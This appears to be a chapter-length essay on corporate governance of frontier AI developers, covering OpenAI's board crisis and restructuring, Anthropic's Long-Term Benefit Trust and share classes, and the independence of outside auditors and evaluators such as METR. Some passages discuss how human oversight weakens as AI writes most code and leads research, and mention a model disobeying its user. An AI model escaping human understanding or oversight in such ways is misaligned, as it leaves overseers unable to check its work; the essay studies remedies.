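Hall's external board is only a proposal, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each placed people with no share in the profits above their executives. These *mission guardians* are directors or trustees installed to protect the company's stated purpose, and they may put that purpose ahead of investors' returns. Everyone below them, including the chief executive, can still grow rich from the company's success.

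Barring board members and trustees from holding shares removes only one source of pressure on them. Someone still has to appoint them, and someone may be able to remove them. They learn most of what they know about a model from the staff who built it. Even with full legal authority, they may be unable to enforce their decisions, as OpenAI's directors found in November 2023.

### OpenAI's capped profit

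OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power, and limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

The cap mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. An investor who had earned ten times the original stake still wanted the next dollar of profit as much as a shareholder in any other company would. The main protection was the nonprofit's board, which controlled the subsidiary and had a duty to ensure that highly capable AI benefited humanity. Most board members could not hold shares in the business. The board members chose their own successors, and investors had no vote.

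By Madison's standards, this board was well protected, because its directors did not depend on the people they oversaw for their seats or incomes. Its weakness was that it had little power beyond its legal authority.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him then left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened in a letter to move to Microsoft, the company's largest investor (Fried and Reiter, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors behind the dismissal, also signed the letter.

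The board gave way, without any court challenge, because most of OpenAI's value lay in employees who could leave. If they had left, the directors would have controlled a company of about 70 people, while the other 700 did much the same work at Microsoft, which had no such board. By refusing to give in, the board could have ended up with less control over the research than it did by giving in.

The employees also had money at stake. They had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Money alone does not account for their revolt, though. Many were loyal to Altman, and the directors gave them almost no explanation, which left any employee who privately shared the board's worries with no evidence to cite to colleagues.

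Accounts differ on whether safety caused the dispute. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety, whereas Fried and Reiter think the directors acted "apparently in part for safety-related reasons". The two explanations overlap, because directors who cannot rely on what a chief executive tells them cannot judge whether a model is safe. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that its members learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. But the directors did not dismiss Altman to stop a particular model, so the episode is better evidence of how guardians depend on information and staff support than of what would happen if they blocked a dangerous release.

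### OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit subsidiary with a public benefit corporation that issues ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares and can appoint and remove every director of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, set conditions before agreeing not to oppose the change.

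One of these conditions applies directly to releases. According to Stokel-Walker, California's memorandum lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee require changes to safety procedures and halt a model even if it meets the company's own thresholds. Fried and Reiter add that directors must ignore investors' interests on safety and security. In the release example from the start, the committee could order the six-week test without deciding how much lost revenue it was worth.

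The committee's power to hold back a model is also easier to use than the power the 2023 board relied on, which was to dismiss the chief executive. When the board dismissed a popular chief executive, a disagreement about one person's honesty became a fight over the whole company. Holding back one model leaves the executives in their jobs and the staff with their shares, so fewer people have reason to revolt.

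The Foundation's directors are less separate from the company than its legal position suggests. When Fried and Reiter wrote, all but one of the directors also sat on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar interviewed by Stokel-Walker, thought the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, but said of the shared directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

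The Foundation also has a lot of money at stake. At OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, its 26% stake is worth $325 billion, and a 10% fall in the share price would cost it $32.5 billion that it could have given away. In the threshold model, large and small shareholders have the same threshold, so a Foundation that considered only its endowment would release every AI model that an ordinary shareholder would. Its directors may never receive any of that money, but they can sincerely justify a launch to themselves as a way to pay for medical research.

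Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor of OpenAI, sued in 2024 to stop it from abandoning its nonprofit purpose. A federal judge refused in March 2025 to block the restructuring while the case continued, and the new structure was still in place in November 2026. The attorneys general, not Musk, obtained the conditions that now bind the company.

Those conditions may not be permanent. A critic of the structure told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might well ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure made it difficult to go public at a reasonable valuation. The attorneys general would have to consent, which protects the public more than a promise the company could withdraw by itself. But outsiders would struggle to tell whether the present arrangement was working because, as Aprill pointed out, OpenAI has to disclose very little about how it governs itself.

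### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic raised money as a public benefit corporation rather than a charity, and in 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose some of its directors. Anthropic described five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the Trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. The board now has seven seats, and the Trust elects four.

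Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that their involvement could either preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

Four trustees held office in late October 2026, and one seat was empty. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists them:

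- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

The trustees are accomplished people whose reputations do not depend on Anthropic, but none of them earned those reputations in AI safety. Mowshowitz judged the Trust to be a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If engineers disagreed about what a test result meant, the trustees would need someone else to explain it.

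The trustees would not usually see the result. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus expressly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors and give advice, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives run the company. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment and the resulting plan to release a model are adequate (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that these two officials defer to the board.

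The policy makes one important exception, requiring both the board and the Trust to approve the risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its systems add little to the risks other companies already create. This argument is convenient for operators, so it makes sense to require a disinterested opinion. But someone must first decide that a report relies heavily on the argument. In the release example, executives who blamed the test's confusing instructions would not need this approval, even if they were really worried about the rival's launch.

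The Trust also has a right to advance notice of certain events. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's analysis of the company's charter, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. Notice lets the trustees object beforehand through the directors they elect. Releasing a risky model involves neither kind of transfer.

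### Votes without shares in the profits

Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 added new groups to this structure. The company now has five classes of stock, and three of them carry votes but no right to profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | At most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
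| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Trust's single share lets it elect four of the seven directors, and the founders' 50.1% does not let them outvote it on those seats. The founders' single share lets them elect the other three and decide nearly everything else that stockholders vote on.

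Founders normally lose control as they sell or give away stock. Before the offering, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, owned about 2% of the company, one of the smallest stakes of any founder and chief executive to take a company public in recent decades. The seven founders own 240 million shares each, together roughly 9% of the company. The special share keeps them in charge even if they honour their pledge to give most of that stock away, and new stock cannot dilute its votes.

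The founders control how the special share votes only if most of them agree. Otherwise, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so ordinary investors decide the outcome. For example, if 60% of Class A votes are for a proposal, 60% of the special share's votes also count for it, and it passes. The special share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

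After that, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes this as an older defence against hostile takeovers. Replacing a majority of seven directors normally takes two annual elections. Anthropic has also planned for someone with no commitment to its mission acquiring the Trust's share. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions.

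### Who can override the Trust

Descriptions of the Trust from before the flotation may be out of date, because the company rewrote its structure as it went public. Fried and Reiter write that, under the earlier arrangement, a large enough majority of stockholders could terminate the Trust and remove the directors it had chosen. They call this power a "kill switch". loops looked for it in the charter in early October 2026 and did not find it. The charter allowed the Trust's stock to become ordinary stock only if the Trust and large majorities of several other classes agreed. loops inferred that the kill switch must be in the Trust's agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

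Anthropic filed that agreement with its prospectus on 26 October. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) is consistent with this, having earlier described the employees' stock as a source of tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. The cover of the prospectus describes those issues only as "certain limited matters", so the claim that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust rests mainly on Mowshowitz's reading.

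Public investors cannot oversee AI on their own. Lichtenberg reports Anthropic's warning that their votes will usually not change the result.

If Mowshowitz is right, the power to override the Trust has passed from the people who finance Anthropic to the people who run it. That protects the Trust from a fund manager who wants faster growth or a buyer who cares nothing for the mission, but does much less to protect it from the operators it is meant to restrain. Employees other than the founders cannot profit directly from their special votes, but they also hold ordinary shares. Anthropic's staff may be able to overrule the Trust by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff overruled their board in 2023 by threatening to leave.

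The founders might use this power well. They created the Trust, and they would keep their own special share even after a disagreement with investors. But a trust that can act only while the founders and staff consent mainly protects against outsiders, including anyone who might later try to buy the company.

### Guardians who do too little

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to be weak. Guardians gain nothing by pursuing the mission energetically, and they face constant pressure from founders, investors and employees who stand to profit. Guardians can avoid a lot of conflict by accepting each reassuring explanation they are given.

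Anthropic's board gave these critics some evidence in 2026. The Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April. Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left a board of six, three of them elected by the Trust. Under the charter at the time, as loops explains, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The Trust therefore did not fully use its main power for more than four months, while Anthropic prepared the largest public offering in history.

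Finding a good director takes time, and nothing suggests that the other three Trust directors voted with the executives. But a vacancy was enough to weaken the Trust's control, even without a rival or a regulator capturing anyone.

Sharma reports that one of the board seats in the Trust's majority carries additional approval requirements. If another party can refuse the Trust's candidate for that seat, the Trust can freely fill only three of the seven seats. The Trust's power also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, so the company does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. It has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee.

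Investors without votes may still have influence. Google holds mainly non-voting stock, but *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic could ask Google for another $10 billion in financing after the offering, subject to conditions. A company that expects to need such money has reason to keep the investor happy. Trustees cannot remove this pressure, but they can choose directors willing to withstand it.

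Sharma proposes a practical test of whether a company could afford a delay ordered by its guardians. Before approving a launch, the finance chief would model a 90-day delay, including the continuing computing bills, the obligations to customers, and the effect on cash and pay. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the guardians have little real power to order it. Anthropic would probably pass because it has enough cash.

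### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter, who study corporate law at Harvard, accept that guardians may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much and harm both the investors and the mission. Guardians do not answer to investors or share their losses, so nothing makes them consider whether a bold step will achieve its aim.

Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Unilever, a consumer-goods company, bought it in 2000 and agreed to an independent board that chose its own members and could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". For about twenty years the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel.

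Consumers organised counterboycotts, several American states sold their Unilever investments, and the directors and Unilever went to court. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and in territories under Israeli control. The directors had considered those sales incompatible with their mission, but their actions made the sales harder to stop. Unilever separated its ice-cream business from the rest of the company in 2025.

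Fried and Reiter see the same "double trouble" at OpenAI. Altman's dismissal nearly wiped out the investors, and several of the researchers most concerned with safety, including Sutskever, later left to start rival companies. OpenAI may have become less safe as a result.

The cases show clearly that guardians can defeat their own purpose, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens. By Fried and Reiter's count, only these two companies have ever had guardians whom investors could not remove, and one of them went about twenty years without a public crisis. Any quiet success in that time, such as Unilever dropping a bad idea because it expected an objection, would not appear in the record. Some of the losses also had other causes. Unilever's market value fell by billions, and its chief executive later stepped down, but he had also angered shareholders in January 2022 with a failed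 bid for a rival's consumer-health business.

One could also draw the opposite lesson from the same events. Unilever overruled one set of guardians by making a separate deal with the Israeli company, and OpenAI's staff overruled the other by threatening to leave. The mission suffered when the guardians acted and then lost. They might have succeeded with stronger powers, or chosen a smaller step if they had better understood how weak they were. Fried and Reiter's evidence therefore supports careful judgement about which powers to use at least as well as it supports giving investors a veto.

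### What a kill switch costs

Fried and Reiter nonetheless expect future companies to copy Anthropic's original design. A guardian who knows that investors can end the arrangement will hesitate before taking a reckless step, and investors can limit the damage if the guardian takes it anyway. This protection may also make investors more willing to fund the company, which cannot influence how anyone builds AI without raising money.

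In the threshold model's earlier example, the public gains from waiting once the risk of an accident exceeds 0.5%, but shareholders gain only above 10%. If the risk is 5% and the guardians order a month's delay, the delay costs shareholders $1 billion and saves them an expected $500 million. They are $500 million worse off, while the public gains an expected $9 billion. Shareholders who cared only about money, and could dismiss the guardians at no cost, would do so. They would keep only guardians who ordered delays solely when the risk was above 10%, when shareholders would want a delay anyway. Those guardians would not protect the public when the risk was between 0.5% and 10%, which is what the company had appointed them to do.

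In practice, assembling the large majority needed to use a kill switch takes time and effort, and dismissing a safety body looks bad. A loss of $500 million is about 0.03% of the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion, and few investors would start a public fight over it. Guardians are therefore fairly free to act in small disputes, but investors would have strong reason to use the kill switch if the guardians wanted to hold back a model for a year or abandon a profitable line of research.

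It also matters who holds the switch. Investors with holdings in many companies would suffer if an AI accident damaged the whole economy, so they have some reason to let the guardians act. An employee with $44 million in one company has much less reason to do so. But employees know far more about the model, and some joined because of the mission. On Mowshowitz's account of the rules, the founders could not use the switch without the staff, so staff who agreed with the guardians that a model was dangerous could block its use.

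A company could let investors keep the power to remove the guardians but reduce the harm by delaying its effect. If a removal vote took effect only after 60 days, the guardians could finish a six-week test and publish the result before they lost their seats. Investors could still end a long campaign like the one at Ben & Jerry's. Guardians who expected to lose office might still hold back, but they would know they had time to complete at least one investigation.

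### Who can enforce a public benefit

Lawsuits can also protect a company's stated purpose, but Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both incorporated, lets very few people bring them. Only stockholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its purposes. If the company's shares trade on an exchange, those stockholders need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares. People whom a dangerous model might harm can't sue on this ground unless they own stock.

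Winning would be difficult because a court will uphold a balancing decision by informed and disinterested directors unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it. Under Delaware law, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in such a decision, unless it would also do so in an ordinary company. A director with $19.9 billion in shares can therefore count as disinterested when deciding how much profit to give up for safety, although for most purposes outside a Delaware court that director has a conflict of interest.

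Enforcing the Trust is harder still for an outside investor. Sharma explains that to sue, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes continuously for a year and keep them until the lawsuit ends. In a company worth $1.5 trillion, that means tens of billions of dollars in stock. The trustees, the company and the founders' group can each enforce the agreement without meeting this condition. If the founders and the trustees agreed to ignore part of the agreement, hardly anyone else could object in court.

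OpenAI's overseers answer to more independent enforcers, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can act without owning shares and earn nothing from a launch. But the attorneys general need evidence that something has gone wrong, and an AI company's internal safety procedures compete with their other duties for attention. Because they are elected, they might also be reluctant, or too eager, to confront one of California's most valuable companies.

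### Foundations that own companies

Besides OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, supporters of mission guardians can point to the many large businesses in northern Europe, especially in Denmark, that charitable foundations control. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, has about 77% of the votes in the drug maker Novo Nordisk but only about 28% of its shares, close to the size of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI.

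These companies have survived without owners who want to get rich. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and three colleagues compared Danish companies owned by foundations with other Danish companies. The foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. This may be partly because founders are more likely to endow a foundation with a company that is already sound.

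Henry Hansmann and Thomsen compared the foundations with one another in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013). Companies performed better when the foundation kept its distance from their management, for instance by having different people on the two boards. Hansmann and Thomsen suggested that distance made the foundation's directors more objective. This counts against the overlapping boards at OpenAI, although they measured financial performance, not restraint.

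That difference limits the comparison. A Danish foundation usually wants its company to prosper for a long time, because the dividends pay for its grants. It has to resist short-term investors, who might load the company with debt or sell it, and patience is enough for that. An AI guardian needs more than patience, because it may have to resist a launch that would make the company more valuable for decades while putting other people at risk.

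In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's chairman and six other directors announced that they would leave after a dispute with the Foundation. The Foundation's own chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, then became chairman of the company's board. The Foundation had the power to act against a sitting board and was willing to use it, which many people doubt is true of the boards and trusts that oversee AI companies. But it acted because it thought the directors had responded too slowly to competition in the American market for obesity drugs. Public regulators, not the Foundation, decide whether those drugs are safe enough to sell.

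## Outside auditors and who pays them

Directors and trustees who own no shares still learn about a new model from the people who built it. An outside auditor can give them a second account of the evidence, and give the public one that the company did not write. But in most industries the organisation being audited pays the auditor, so a company that has removed a conflict of interest from its board can reintroduce one when it hires an auditor.

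### How an interest enters an audit

Suppose the company in the release example hires an outside firm to judge whether the test or the model is at fault. The company can influence the answer long before the report, starting with its choice of firm.

Suppose the true risk of an accident is 1%, and honest auditors would give estimates spread evenly between 0.2% and 1.8%. A company that picks an auditor at random will, on average, get the true figure. If it instead consults seven honest auditors and hires the one with the lowest estimate, it will get 0.4% on average. That is below 0.5%, the risk at which waiting becomes worthwhile for the public.

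An auditing firm that hopes for next year's contract has reason to interpret ambiguous results in the company's favour, even if this year's fee is fixed. The company also controls what the auditor sees. An auditor who can test the model but not interview its engineers may never learn that some of them expect the behaviour behind those results to recur once customers have the model.

Companies usually read an auditor's draft before publication, and they have good reason to, since auditors make mistakes and may reveal secrets. But this review lets companies soften a sentence or cut the evidence for it. Someone must also decide what happens after a bad finding. The company can ignore the audit if nothing happens, but if a bad finding stops the launch, the company has far more to gain from influencing every earlier step of the audit. An audit with real consequences therefore needs a more independent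 auditor than an advisory audit does.

### Polluting factories in Gujarat

The best field evidence on changing these arrangements comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Its more polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

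Researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new arrangement for two years. The other 240 carried on as before.

| | Usual arrangement | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed rate |
| Who rechecked the readings | Usually nobody | A second team, for a random 20% of readings |
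| What accuracy earned | Nothing | In the second year, higher pay for readings that matched the rechecks |

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, a pattern that honest measurement would be very unlikely to produce.

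Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't be used to separate their effects. Random assignment stopped plants from choosing a lenient auditor. Central payment removed auditors' fear of losing a client, and the fixed rate was high enough to cover proper measurements. Rechecks made lying risky, and auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. Any one of these might account for most of the improvement, or might have achieved little without the others. The improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones, because auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under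 the new one. Reporting also improved after the bonus began, but that may be because auditors had learned by then that the rechecks were real.

The experiment supports combining random assignment of auditors with rechecks of a fifth of the readings. A regulator may want to copy only the random assignment, because it costs almost nothing, whereas the rechecks cost money every year.

The plants cleaned up because the regulator could fine them, cut off their water and electricity, or close them. Honest reports gave the regulator better information to act on. If nobody had been able to enforce the audits, the air might have stayed just as dirty.

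In an AI version of this scheme, developers would pay into a common fund, its managers would assign auditors at random, and a second team would rerun some of the tests. Measurement can settle whether a chimney exceeds the legal limit, and two competent teams with the same instrument should get similar readings. But two competent teams can honestly disagree about why a model disobeyed its user. Rechecks could therefore catch an AI auditor who invented or omitted a result, but they would be much less effective against one who interpreted every result in the client's favour. Random assignment would also work less well, because with a handful of developers and perhaps a few qualified auditors, everyone could guess which auditor would be assigned.

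### When the borrower began to pay for its rating

Credit rating involves more judgement than measuring soot, and one episode in its history comes close to isolating the effect of who pays. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. They used to sell these grades to investors. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. This arrangement, in which the issuer chooses and pays the agency that rates its bonds, is called *issuer-pays*.

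In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout, so its ratings served as a benchmark to control for other changes in the economy.

While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After bond issuers began paying instead, S&P's ratings rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were expected to bring it larger fees or that came from weaker borrowers, who had the most to gain from a higher rating.

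S&P may have been too severe before 1974, so its higher ratings may have been more accurate. The comparison with Moody's cannot show which agency was right. But a general correction should have raised ratings across the board, and it is unlikely that S&P had been too severe only with the borrowers whose fees or needs gave it a reason to be generous.

### Whether reputation keeps auditors honest

Auditors and rating agencies can reasonably reply that their business depends on credibility. A borrower pays for a rating only because investors believe it, so an agency that flatters its clients destroys the credibility they are paying for. Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison, economists at the US Federal Reserve, found support for this in 2003. If agencies protected valuable clients, they would be slow to downgrade them, and bond prices would fall well before the ratings did. Covitz and Harrison did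 not find that pattern, and concluded that agencies' concern for their reputation outweighed the conflict of interest.

This concern is weaker when an auditor has more clients. Suppose an auditor has *n* equally valuable clients. It would lose one of them by refusing to write a flattering report, and all of them if someone exposed the flattery. An auditor that cared only about money would therefore stay honest if the chance of exposure were greater than 1/*n*. That threshold is 0.1% for an auditor with 1,000 clients, but 20% for one that serves only five frontier AI developers.

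This reasoning failed at Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's false accounts and lost almost everything, even though Enron provided well under 1% of its worldwide revenue. The partners in Houston who handled the account depended on Enron far more than the firm did. A large client may determine the careers of a few people in one office, even though the whole firm shares the reputation they put at risk.

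More competition between auditors can make their judgments less reliable. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third credit rating agency, Fitch, took more of the market, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became less useful for predicting default. A firm has less reason to protect its reputation if it expects to lose business anyway. This complicates AI policy, because more auditors are needed than now exist, but it would be better if they did not compete for developers' favour.

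Reputation had some value even in Gujarat. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), a companion article by Duflo and her colleagues, found that some auditors did good work under the old system. They appeared to earn more, although the estimates were imprecise, and plants that hired them incurred fewer costly penalties. Most auditors still reported what their clients wanted. Reputation can therefore sustain a few honest auditors without making the typical audit reliable. It also works only when events expose bad work. Bonds default often enough for investors to compare ratings with results, whereas an AI auditor could approve risky models for years before an accident revealed the mistake.

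### Proposals for auditing AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for auditing AI companies. Outside experts would get secure access to confidential information so they could verify developers' safety claims. The audit would cover the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and uses unreleased models.

Several of the proposed rules address the auditor's interests. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and be free of commercial influence, which would plainly rule out owning shares in the client. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People moving between an AI company and an audit firm, in either direction, would have to wait for a cooling-off period. Auditors would choose their own tests and measures rather than merely confirm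 the ones the company had picked.

The plan is less definite about payment. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the company under audit, but do not make any one of them a condition of going ahead. Disclosure and cooling-off periods would not remove the incentive that Jiang, Stanford and Xie observed at S&P. Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

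The plan grades audits by how much the auditor must take on trust, from AI Assurance Level 1 to Level 4. Level 1 is the best current practice. At Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. Only at Level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody yet has the technical means for audits at Level 3 or 4. A company that decides what to show can therefore still mislead an honest auditor who has every independence safeguard.

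Some of the plan's contributors work for organisations that would gain from a large audit market, such as Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, and UL Solutions, a product-testing company. This is a reason to examine closely the claim that private auditors should do this work, though it does not make the plan wrong. It is much less reason to doubt the rules that would restrict those auditors.

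AEF-1, a voluntary standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, is more modest. Outside evaluators use its checklist to show that they had a basic level of independence, access and transparency. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that it covers access to models, data and documents but does not require access to the underlying code, the development process or the people involved. In the release example, an evaluator could satisfy AEF-1 without speaking to the engineers who disagreed about the test.

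A company can also hire someone to check whether it follows its own safety rules. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish this from judging whether the rules are good. The distinction matters because AI companies write the rules themselves, so a developer with a lax safety framework could pass a rigorous compliance review.

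Homewood and colleagues describe cheaper and stricter versions of an outside review. In the minimal version, a large accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't have to delay anything until the result is in. In the fullest version, experts also examine the company's technical systems, the public sees a summary, and the company must hold off on certain actions until it complies in key areas. A company could truthfully call either one an independent review, though they would give the public very different amounts of assurance.

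They also cite evidence that people perform better when they expect an audit, and that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers, though others may censor themselves. Letting outsiders in also carries a security risk. One study counted 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that came through third parties. A company that limits an auditor's access may therefore be hiding bad news, protecting its models from theft, or both.

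### Auditing what the staff understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose examining the people, whereas most audits examine a product or the paperwork about it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and one OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, has admitted, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." By Anthropic's count in August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general request while a human supervised and approved the result, which a supervisor can do without understanding the work.

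In a *comprehension audit*, an independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. The people responsible then explain it in a meeting, without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. Someone in the group must thoroughly understand the work's design and how it behaves in practice, and the group must be familiar with the main findings. Nobody has to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field knows.

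If the group fails, it stops developing that work and any release that depends on it until the group can pass. Repeated failures suspend the group's authority to release anything and force it to withdraw affected releases. The staff can appeal.

The company would accept these consequences before it knew which launch they might delay. This would stop it from debating what a bad result means after seeing it, which is one of the easiest ways to neutralise an audit. Live questions are also harder to prepare for than a request for documents. But a team can understand its model perfectly and still release it too early, so the method would catch ignorance better than self-interest. Bodkin and colleagues support their proposal with data showing that human review has declined in leading open-source AI projects, but this is evidence that the problem exists, not yet that the remedy works. An auditor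 who works among the researchers every day might also befriend them and hesitate to fail their work.

### An evaluator that takes no fees

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' claims about risk. It has accepted no money from AI companies, and it turns down donations from frontier AI companies' employees. According to METR, donors provide most of its income, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Developers do give it large quantities of free tokens (units of model usage). Funding rules also can't remove the temptation for METR's staff to join the companies they evaluate, where they could presumably earn far more.

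Donors also have views, and a sceptic could suspect that METR, whose mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, prefers alarming results because they might make its work seem more urgent to its donors. Its record gives little support for this suspicion, since in 2026 it twice agreed with Anthropic that the risk it was reviewing was low.

METR depends on developers for access, and that dependence is harder to remove. Nobody paid for the work when METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to test the model. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. An earlier note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that METR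 had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

Anthropic widened the access in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic gave up any veto over what the team publishes but kept the right to redact narrow categories of information fixed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

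In the same announcement, Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets this standard on equity and fees. Its operational independence is less clear, because its staff work in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's laptops, under an arrangement that Anthropic chose to offer. After months in the same building, they may also come to share the company's view, as people in the laboratory came to share a client's view even though they had nothing to gain from the client's success.

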